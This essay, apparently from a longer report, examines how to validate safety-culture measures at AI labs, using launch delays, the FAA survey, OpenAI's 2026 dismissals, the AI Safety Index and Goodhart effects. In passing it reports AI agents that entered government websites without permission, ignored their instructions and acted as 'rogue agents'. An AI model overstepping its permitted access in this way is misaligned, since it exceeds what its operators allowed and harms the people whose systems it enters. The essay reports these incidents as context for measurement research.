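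This is close to what the prediction describes, since staff raised a safety problem and a release date moved. But the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. An agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have delayed it too. To judge whether safety concerns caused the delay, an auditor would need to know when researchers first objected, what the launch plan was at that time, and how OpenAI had handled similar findings when it wasn't under public scrutiny.

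### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision, and six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

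The delay was one of several measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It will try out a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days.
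- The staff it is moving to safety and security include several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the earlier moves are indefinite and that the training delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the 42-day training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, a figure the group thinks is a slight underestimate. That is 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, and the main reason seems to be that the rest of Anthropic's research carries on. The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, Lifland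 expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose six weeks of sales from it, even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only three days. The lost sales matter more for judging the company's culture, while Lifland's estimate is the relevant one for judging how much safer the delay makes anyone.

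Investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise may have had other causes, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, a delay that raises a company's value belongs in the bottom row of the first table rather than the middle row.

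The delay may also have been less of a competitive sacrifice than it looks. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay, and that OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. If two rivals slow down together, neither loses much ground to the other. Both companies may also have been trying to influence legislation or get ahead of it.

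A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Finding out would require internal records. An auditor would compare the January date with the schedule from before the decision and check how the chips reserved for pretraining were used in the meantime. Anthropic might permit this, since it has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

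Another commenter described the transfers of researchers as a further sacrifice. The transfers do seem harder to fake than a launch date, because colleagues notice when a model-building team loses its senior people and can tell whether the new jobs are real.

### A launch-decision indicator

Published delays have no denominator. The public knows that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how many models and features it launched with a serious problem still open. A lab can supply the missing half from its own records:

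launch-decision indicator = decisions in which a safety finding changed the date, scope or safeguards / all decisions made with a serious safety finding open

A team might change a launch's scope by releasing the model to 500 trusted testers instead of everyone, or change its safeguards by adding a filter. Suppose a team makes 12 launch decisions in a year, 4 of them with a serious finding still open. If it postpones one of those four launches, narrows another, adds a safeguard to a third and goes ahead with the fourth unchanged, its indicator is 75 per cent. The indicator excludes the other eight launches so that it doesn't penalise teams for fixing problems early.

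The indicator needs strict rules, or a generous manager will find a safety reason for every late product:

- The team records its planned date, users and safeguards before the final tests.
- Someone outside the team grades each finding without knowing the team's survey score or what happened to the launch.
- A delay counts only if the rest of the product was ready on the original date.
- The record shows who made the decision, whether a law or company rule required it, and what the delay was expected to cost.

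The public cases show why these rules matter.

| Case | Earlier safety finding | What changed | Main difficulty in counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Training schedule and Astra's wider release | The company's own framework called for a slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behaviour | Release date | Political pressure that week |
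| Anthropic, Mythos model | Unclear | Release, by four months | Known from the chief executive's defence of the company |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Start of pretraining | A higher standard, not a specific finding |

The Mythos case comes from Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Sources can disagree even on basic facts. Beaumont reported that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, while the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Either would count as a change, but the length would be unknown for a delay and infinite for a cancellation, so a lab should count changes first and analyse their length separately.

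The indicator gives no credit for delays like Anthropic's in November, which came before anything had gone wrong. A company that slows down this early is arguably more careful than one that waits for a bad result. But crediting every unprompted delay would be worse, because any missed deadline could then be counted as caution. It would be better to list these delays separately and ask for stronger evidence of their cause.

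### The correlation that would count as support

Company leaders made all the delay decisions in the table, and each delay affected many teams at once, so the delays cannot explain why one team scores higher than another. For team-level scores, the useful decisions are the smaller ones that teams make or strongly influence, such as whether to release a feature, widen access to a tool or run a risky experiment.

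Across such teams, a correlation between the culture score and the indicator would support the survey if it fell in the range already predicted for launch decisions, 0.20 to 0.40. Chance affects the indicator a good deal, because most teams face few of these decisions. Suppose teams' true rates average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With four decisions per team, the reliability of the indicator is

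0.04 / (0.04 + 0.21 / 4) = 0.43

where 0.04 is the variance of the true rates and 0.21 is the average variance of a single yes-or-no decision. If the survey's reliability is 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as only about 0.29.

The prediction about resources has the same scope. To test it, the lab should compare only what teams choose to add beyond compulsory testing, which every team has to do regardless of its culture.

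A sharper test is to divide launch decisions by how costly a delay would be. Teams with a weak culture may be happy to wait when nothing depends on it, so the gap between teams should widen as the price rises. Here is the pattern that would support the survey, with invented figures:

| Share of decisions changed by a serious finding | Cheap to delay | Costly to delay |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring teams | 80% | 65% |
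| Low-scoring teams | 70% | 30% |

Comparing the groups also requires far less data when the safer choice takes a lot of time or money. A lab would need about 31 such decisions from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 65 and 30 per cent. When the safer choice takes little time or money, it would need about 290 decisions from each group for the same chance of detecting the difference between 80 and 70 per cent. It would need more of both kinds if decisions by the same team tend to go the same way. If the gap were just as wide for the second kind, the high-scoring teams might simply have looser deadlines.

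Detecting an overall correlation of 0.30 would require about 85 teams. At four qualifying decisions per team, that makes 340 decisions, which a large company might take a year or two to accumulate. The lab must survey the teams before they make those decisions, and it should control for engagement.

A correlation of zero across sixty teams would be disappointing but not decisive, because the lab would need a zero result from about 97 teams to rule out a true correlation of 0.20, the bottom of the predicted range. A clearly negative correlation would be more damaging, especially for costly decisions, because it would mean teams more confident in their own safety tended to be less willing to wait.

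## Scores before and after an organizational shock: the FAA survey and OpenAI in 2026

When researchers compare different teams, they can't rule out that the high scorers differ in some other way, such as having looser deadlines. Comparing a team with itself a month earlier removes most of those differences. If something damaged the team's safety culture during that month, its score on a valid measure should fall. The score should rise again once the lab repairs the damage, and it should hardly change when people are only in a worse mood.

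### Changing the attribute to test the measure

Cronbach and Meehl suggested this kind of test for attributes that are hard to compare between people by any other means. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to infer how personally involved people feel from their memory for unfinished tasks. The researcher makes them care about one task but not another, then checks whether they remember more of the first.

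The psychologist Stanley Porteus defended his maze test with evidence from a more drastic change, brain surgery. Patients did worse on the maze after their operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and Porteus argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. His argument depends on the contrast between the tests, because patients who did worse on everything might simply have been unwell. Similarly, a fall in lab staff's scores on raising concerns means little if their scores on pay and the cafeteria fall just as far.

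A measure can also be too sensitive. If a survey's scores drop a full point after every bad headline, a board can't use them to learn how the lab normally behaves. Safety climate should respond within days, but culture lasts longer, so a drop in scores that disappears after three weeks is evidence only about climate.

### The FAA survey of 2019

In late 2019, after two Boeing 737 Max 8 airliners had crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed the roughly 7,000 people in its Aviation Safety office about safety culture. About a quarter responded. The FAA did not publish the results, and the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) relies on excerpts leaked to the press because the committee that wrote it had not seen the survey.

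Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure. In the survey and in focus groups in early 2020, staff and managers described an unwritten code that favoured "liberal-minded" judgements of risk. One person compared meetings with Boeing to going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Many said companies complained to senior leaders or to Congress about FAA employees who got in their way.

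These complaints are too specific to dismiss as low morale, but they don't show how the crashes affected the FAA's culture. There are at least three possible explanations. The culture may have been poor for years, or it may have got worse shortly before the survey. Or pressure from industry may have been unchanged, and the crashes made staff less willing to excuse it. A survey from 2017 would have helped, because only the first explanation implies that scores were already low then. Separating the other two would also have required records of conduct, such as how often managers overruled engineers each year.

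The closest thing to an earlier measurement suggests the opposite. A 2018 National Academies report on drones described the FAA's culture as inclined towards zero risk and criticized it for holding back innovation. But an outside committee formed that judgement while studying a different technology, so it can't serve as a baseline for what staff said a year later.

The low response rate could also distort the results. Suppose 40 per cent of the whole office disagreed that decisions were data-driven, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed responded to the survey, compared with 22 per cent of their colleagues. The response rate would be 25 per cent, and 48 per cent of respondents would disagree, which is about what the FAA found. If both groups responded at the same rate to a second survey, disagreement would fall by eight points to 40 per cent, even if nobody had changed their mind.

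Congress later required a survey of the office every year. In January 2022 the FAA had not yet settled the questionnaire, and it later said it planned to finish the first annual survey by September, almost three years after the original one. In the meantime it had introduced a confidential reporting system, which had received roughly 400 reports. If scores rose in 2022, the FAA could not tell whether the reporting system had helped, memory of the crashes had faded, or the unhappiest engineers had left. The National Academies advise organizations to pair periodic surveys with monthly or quarterly checks, which would at least narrow down when a change began.

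### OpenAI in October 2026

Two events at OpenAI became public within three days of each other, and a good culture measure should have responded to them differently.

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, that Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent audit of it, and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

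Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

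In its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired broke company policy. In an internal memo, a research leader denied retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included placing outside auditors inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which quotes the memo, adds that OpenAI had not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. It also found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

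On October 3, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay about his resignation from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In his view, the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

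OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. These steps could all be useful, but a company can take them without changing the habits Robinson complained about.

The dismissals may have changed what staff expected to happen to them if they spoke up. If so, scores should have changed too. Robinson's essay described a condition he thought already existed. If he was right, the relevant scores should have been low well before October, and staff had little reason to answer differently after the essay appeared. The two events came so close together that even a weekly survey could not have separated their effects by timing, and would have had to separate them by question and by team.

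The table gives the changes that a good measure should have shown. The sizes are judgements, in standard deviations of individual answers.

| Questions or records | Expected change | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing risks with approved outside evaluators | Fall of 0.4 to 0.6 in teams that do this; less elsewhere | Within two weeks |
| Raising concerns inside the company | Fall of 0.3 to 0.6 in safety teams, at most 0.2 in product teams | Within two weeks, perhaps further after the researchers' letter of October 8 |
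| Safety against launch dates | No fall, and perhaps a small rise, because OpenAI had just held back a model | Within two weeks |
| Knowledge of hazards | No change | – |
| Enthusiasm for the company | Similar fall in all teams | Within days, followed by some recovery |
| Share of known problems that safety teams had put in writing | Fall | One to two months |

Scores on some safety questions should fall while others hold steady or rise, so the evidence would be the pattern of changes across questions. An average of all the questions might hardly have moved.

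If the pattern did appear, it would support the survey's validity but wouldn't show who was right about the dismissals, because staff may become more cautious even after a justified dismissal if nobody tells them which rule their colleagues broke. If so, scores in the first two rows should recover within a month or two if OpenAI published clear rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators.

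### Repeated surveys and a comparison group

To detect such changes, a lab needs scores from before the shock, so it has to survey staff during uneventful periods. It could ask eight questions every two weeks. Respondents could label their answers with a private code, which would let an outside body link each person's answers over time without knowing who they are.

Nobody can predict a specific scandal, but a lab can write down in advance how it expects survey scores to change after each kind of event, such as a dismissal, a delayed launch or a change of leader. When an event occurs, someone who has not seen the scores decides within two days what kind it is and which teams it affects most. Both steps come before the next survey, so nobody can fit the prediction to its results.

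The comparison group consists of teams that the event should affect less. Researchers subtract its change from the change in the exposed teams, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a lab dismisses several safety researchers, and these are the average answers out of 7 two weeks before and two weeks after. (The figures are invented.)

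| Questions about | Exposed: before | Exposed: after | Comparison: before | Comparison: after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising concerns | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Knowledge of hazards | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Enthusiasm for the company | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

For raising concerns, the effect is (4.5 − 5.2) − (4.8 − 5.0) = −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5. With a standard deviation of 1.2, this is a fall of 0.42 standard deviations, which is within the predicted range. Enthusiasm fell by half a point in both groups, so lower enthusiasm alone would not explain why the exposed teams' score for raising concerns fell further than the other group's.

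If each group has 120 people who answer both times, and their two answers correlate at 0.60, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.27 points. Surveying different people each time would require two and a half times as many for the same precision. But colleagues' answers tend to change together. If a tenth of the variance in people's changes is between teams of ten, the margin grows to about 0.4, and the interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1.

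The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. A lab can check this against its earlier surveys. If the exposed teams' scores had already been falling by 0.1 points per survey relative to the others, and the after figure comes two surveys later than the before figure, then 0.2 of the 0.5 points would probably have happened anyway. This is a realistic worry at OpenAI, since its safety staff had been dealing with rogue agents since July.

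Everyone at a company hears about a dismissal, so the comparison teams are always affected to some extent. If the dismissals also caused the comparison teams' 0.2-point fall, the full effect on the exposed teams was −0.7, and the method understated it. Staff at another lab would be a less affected comparison group, but other labs have shocks of their own.

One shock is only one event, and something else in the same fortnight might have caused the change, however many people answered the survey. Launches recur, so they allow repeated tests. Robinson's 12 reports in three and a half years average one every three and a half months. Launch staff's scores on questions about weighing safety against launch dates should dip before each launch and recover afterwards. If a worthless survey had an even chance of moving in the predicted direction each time, the probability of it doing so five times in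 a row would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

A planned improvement is a better test of a survey than a scandal because the lab can control its timing. A lab could introduce a written guarantee that staff may discuss risks with approved evaluators, and randomly assign thirty teams to receive it in March and thirty in June. Between those dates, scores on questions about speaking to evaluators should rise only in the first thirty teams. Those teams' scores on questions about launch dates should not change.

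### When a worse culture gets a better score

After a shock, the people with the lowest opinion of the company are often the first to leave. Suppose seven members of a ten-person team rate it 5 and three rate it 2, for an average of 4.1. The three resign, and the shock lowers everyone else's rating by half a point. The average rises to 4.5, even though every remaining member thinks less of the team than before.

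Comparing only people who answered both times removes this error and shows the half-point fall. It also leaves out the views of those who left, who may have known the most. An outside body could put the same questions to leavers, and the lab could report how many low scorers had gone. Departures can also help validate the survey. If staff who gave low answers about raising concerns in September were more likely to be gone by December than equally unenthusiastic colleagues, the questions measured something real beyond enthusiasm.

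Guarded answers can hide the damage too. If the former colleagues of Korbak, Wang and Balesni are as afraid to speak as the three believe, some of them will hardly confide in a company questionnaire. A lab that splits its survey between its own version and an outside body's can watch the gap between them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body's version | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Lab's version | 5.1 | 5.0 |
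| Gap | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The lab's version alone suggests that almost nothing happened. At OpenAI, however, staff might have become more afraid to answer the outside version than the lab's, because they had just seen the company dismiss people in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders. OpenAI would have had to state in writing that staff were free to answer, and some would still have declined. A sudden fall in the response rate among safety teams would itself be worth reporting.

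Loyalty can also raise scores. Staff who feel outsiders are attacking their company may defend it, as OpenAI's staff defended Altman in November 2023. A survey taken in the week of a hostile essay could measure that reaction instead of the safety culture.

A shock can also change the standard people use to judge. To detect this, the lab can ask staff to rate the same hypothetical scenario, called an anchoring vignette, in every survey. If their rating of their own team falls from 5.0 to 4.4 and their rating of the scenario falls from 3.5 to 2.9, they have probably become stricter by 0.6 points while their team stayed the same.

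Stricter judgement after a disaster may be an improvement. FAA engineers who stopped excusing industry pressure after the crashes arguably had a better safety culture than before, although they would have given the agency lower marks. Reading that drop in scores as damage to the culture would be a mistake. The scenario ratings help distinguish stricter judgement from real decline, and so do records of what the engineers did next, such as whether they refused more applications.

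The remaining threat to validity is that bad news lowers morale and changes nothing else. A lab can test for this by checking how its survey scores change after an upset unrelated to safety, such as smaller bonuses. If answers about raising concerns fall as far as they did after the dismissals, the survey is measuring morale. The reverse test is perhaps more convincing. If managers quietly tell two teams to get approval before every conversation with an evaluator, and the press doesn't report it, scores on a good measure should fall only in those two teams.

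### Repeated scores from AI labs

No frontier developer appears to have published safety culture scores from even one staff survey, let alone a series. Anthropic's survey of its staff's expectations about AI comes closest, but it did not measure how the company handles safety, and it covers only August 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety culture changed in October or was already as bad as Robinson says.

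OpenAI itself may be able to compare scores from before and after. Many large companies survey their staff regularly, and even one question about speaking up, asked in both the summer and the autumn, would allow a rough comparison. A lab that had not asked such a question could ask staff to rate an earlier month from memory, but what they had learned since would affect their answers, just as the crashes may have affected the FAA engineers' answers.

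## What happens when scores are published: the AI Safety Index and its company survey

Without staff survey results, outsiders who compare AI developers have to use ratings that other organizations compile, mostly from documents. One of the best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Published grades can push companies to become safer, but also to improve only what the graders look at. A culture measure that works while its results are confidential may therefore stop working once a good score brings a reward.

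### How the Index works

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

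The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire of 34 mostly multiple-choice questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered. The companies filled it in themselves, and no one surveyed their engineers. The institute publishes the answers in full but can't verify them.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, 0 to 10 | Answered questionnaire |
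|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0.0 | Yes, but skipped whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | No |

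Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.30 required for a C+. (One passage of the Index still gives it a C+.) If five experts graded each of the six domains, one expert raising OpenAI's grade by a single step in one domain would have added 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01 to its score, so two such changes would have kept the C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how closely the experts agreed.

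The experts also knew which company they were grading, so a general impression of a company could affect its grades in several domains. Converted to grade points, the governance grades correlate 0.93 with the safety framework grades across the nine companies, and 0.77 with the grades for current harms, which rely more on standard tests of the models. Companies that are careful in one domain may also be careful in the others, but such a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

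Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers choose the safety controls. If Mistral is right, part of its grade reflects its business model rather than safety. But Mistral also has no published safety framework and didn't return the questionnaire.

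### Which indicators concern culture

Only two of the 37 indicators deal with culture itself. One covers reporting culture, and draws on how a company has treated people who spoke up, its non-disparagement agreements, its leaders' statements, leaks, and departures over safety. The other covers risk governance and has six parts, one of them headed "Culture". If the experts weighted all indicators equally, these would determine

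(1/6 × 1/4) + (1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6) = 4.9%

of a company's overall grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on what companies document may undervalue safety culture.

The part headed "Culture" consists mostly of policy text. OpenAI's entry describes its procedure for raising concerns and lists its safety teams, while Z.ai's entry mentions only a safety center with ten or more technical staff. These facts are relevant to culture but don't show how staff behave before a launch.

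The reporting indicator comes closer to measuring conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far behind the leaders, but the experts marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies either. There were no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the experts disagreed about how to interpret that. The institute also treats a lack of leaks as a good sign, although fear can also keep staff from leaking.

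The reporting indicator's example of good practice is at least one anonymous survey in which 70 per cent of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The evidence listed for the nine companies includes no such survey. If the institute began to give much credit for one, a lab could easily exploit the indicator's wording by running several surveys and reporting the best. Suppose 66 per cent of a lab's staff really agree. A single survey of 200 of them would have about a one-in-eight chance of reaching 70 per cent by luck, and the best of four such surveys would have roughly a 40 per cent chance.

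### Scoring culture from a company's own text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, relying entirely on documents. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Three criteria concern culture: leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, risk culture, and speak-up culture.

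NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture, at 75 per cent, for writing that it embeds "risk-aware practices" in daily work, interviews its engineers about early warning signs and holds regular safety drills. xAI scored 50 per cent for leaders' commitment, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". Six months later, the experts who graded xAI for the Index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

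The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they take each framework at face value, so their scores will be too high for a company that promises a lot and does little, and too low for one with good habits but few documents. They also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect.

The score can even depend on which document a company puts its promises in. SaferAI gave xAI 75 per cent for speak-up culture and OpenAI 25 per cent. On the Index's measure of whistleblowing policies, xAI has 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI 5.4. Two measures of much the same thing rank the companies in opposite orders, which Campbell and Fiske would have called a failure of convergent validity. The main reason is probably that SaferAI read only the frameworks, and OpenAI's protections for people who raise concerns are in a separate policy.

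A text score is best read as a measure of what a company is willing to promise in writing. Those promises matter, especially in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The score would also measure culture directly if culture consists of policies and procedures, which is one of the three models that Sherratt and colleagues found. Under the other two models, it is at most indirect evidence. Kroll and colleagues similarly warn against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. They see safety culture as what makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it, and a company can't create that legitimacy by adding a paragraph to its framework.

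### Goodhart pressure

Brundage and colleagues define Goodhart's law as what happens when metrics become compliance targets, and people optimize the metrics instead of the outcomes behind them. The pressure does its damage in steps. Suppose a lab runs a confidential culture survey across its teams, and

score = culture + random error + polish

where polish is anything a manager does to raise the score without changing how the team works. Let culture have a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.5. At first nobody has a reason to polish, and the scores correlate 1 / √1.5 = 0.82 with culture.

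Then the lab starts including the scores in managers' reviews. Some managers hint that the team will lose its budget if it scores low, and others don't. If polish has a variance of 1.5 and is unrelated to culture, the correlation falls to 1 / √3 = 0.58.

But managers with the worst scores have the most to gain. Suppose a manager adds 0.8 points of polish for every point by which the team's culture falls short of the average, and other differences in polish have a variance of 0.5. The correlation is now

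(1 − 0.8) / √(0.2² + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.20

and the survey is nearly useless for finding weak teams. The lab's average may meanwhile have gone up, and the board may be pleased.

How far an indicator suffers depends on the cheapest way to improve it.

| Indicator | Cheapest way to improve it | Does conduct have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Copy a competitor's wording | No |
| Survey average | Hint that low scores will hurt the team | No |
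| Number of reports | Ask every team for two trivial reports a month | Hardly |
| Share of staff who know the reporting channels | Tell staff about the channels | Yes |
| Share of planted problems reported | Notice and report problems | Yes, unless staff learn which are planted |
| Launch decisions changed by a serious finding | Delay or restrict a launch | Yes, unless the lab grades fewer findings as serious |

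Policy text is the easiest evidence for a company to change. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best provision from any competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The study also suggests improvements for each company on each criterion. A company could use these to become safer, or it could quickly copy them into its policy without intending to follow them. The researchers note that companies outside the frontier may publish ambitious frameworks more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

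The Index's information-sharing indicators include whether a company completed the institute's questionnaire. A company can therefore improve its grade by filling in a form, which makes it more transparent but not safer.

### Rewarded scores at a refinery and in schools

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report (2007) found that the refinery's safety goals and rewards had focused on personal injuries. Its low injury rate had been a misleading indicator of both its control of explosion risk and its safety culture. Consultants who surveyed and interviewed workers shortly before the explosion had reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among them.

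The survey therefore gave a better warning than the injury rate, which managers had been rewarded for. But this is one plant, which people study because it exploded, and the injury rate might have been a poor guide even without the rewards. At American nuclear plants, too, staff injuries were only weakly related to survey scores.

Schools offer better evidence of how often people cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious patterns in Chicago pupils' test answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that the rate of cheating responded strongly to small changes in incentives.

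At a lab with sixty teams, 5 per cent would be three teams, too few to change the lab's average much. But if they were the three worst teams, the board would miss the ones it most needed to find. The share could also be higher at a lab, because a manager who asks for favourable answers, unlike a teacher who alters an answer sheet, breaks no obvious rule.

### The EU code of practice

Regulators can create the same pressure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement was due to start on August 2, 2026.

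Measure 8.3 of the code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. It gives seven examples of indicators of one, including these two:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.

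So the code does name staff surveys and the use of reporting channels, but as examples rather than conditions. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, presumes that a company complies if it meets every item on a list. Measure 8.3 contains no such presumption and joins its examples with "and/or". (The Index's summary of the measure mentions the reporting channels but leaves out the surveys.)

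Even if a staff survey is given only as an example, a company would like to have a favourable one ready when the Commission asks questions. Suppose ten companies survey their staff, and five of them have good cultures. While a favourable result brings no benefit, four of the good companies and one of the poor ones get one, so four in five favourable results come from good companies. Once a favourable result helps with the regulator, all five good companies and four of the poor ones get one. Only five in nine favourable results then come from good companies, barely better than the one in two expected from picking companies at random.

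The three survey findings differ in how easily a company can produce them. To raise the share of staff who know the channels, a company has to tell staff about them, which is what the code is meant to achieve. Staff comfort is much easier to fake. Active use of the channels is as ambiguous as any raw report count, even when companies are under no pressure to score well.

The Commission could preserve some of the surveys' value by asking for every survey a company has run, along with its questions, response rate and the name of whoever ran it. A company that can choose which of the seven indicators to present will leave out a bad survey and present its whistleblowing policy instead.

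### Whether consequences belong to validity

Measurement theorists have argued for decades about whether the effects of using a score are relevant to its validity. This debate bears on whether a survey was ever valid if publishing its results spoils it.

Messick made consequences one of his six aspects of validity, but he thought a bad effect counts against a measure only when it comes from a fault in the measure, such as missing content or contamination by something irrelevant. Shepard put more emphasis on use, arguing that people adopt a test because they expect it to achieve something, so evaluators have to check whether it does and what else it causes.

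James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, objected in *Consequential Validity* (1997). He agreed that people should study the effects of tests but didn't want them to call this validity. He defined validity as the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores, and an accurate conclusion stays accurate even if somebody misuses it. Borsboom and colleagues leave even less room for consequences, because their causal definition of validity doesn't mention use.

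Suppose a lab publishes its survey results and staff start rating it higher than they think it deserves. Both sides would see a validity problem, whether or not they call it a "consequence". The scores no longer meet Popham's requirement that the conclusions drawn from them be accurate. They also fail Borsboom and colleagues' test, because loyalty or fear now causes much of the difference between them.

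The theorists disagree about harm caused by publishing accurate scores. For example, a lab might honestly report a poor result and lose its best safety researchers to a competitor, which makes the lab more dangerous. Shepard would include this harm in the evaluation of the survey. Popham would conclude only that publishing was a bad policy. Messick counts harm against a survey only when a fault in the survey caused it, so he is closer to Popham here. But if the survey had never asked about launch pressure, and managers had neglected it because it earned no points, Messick would count the resulting harm against the survey.

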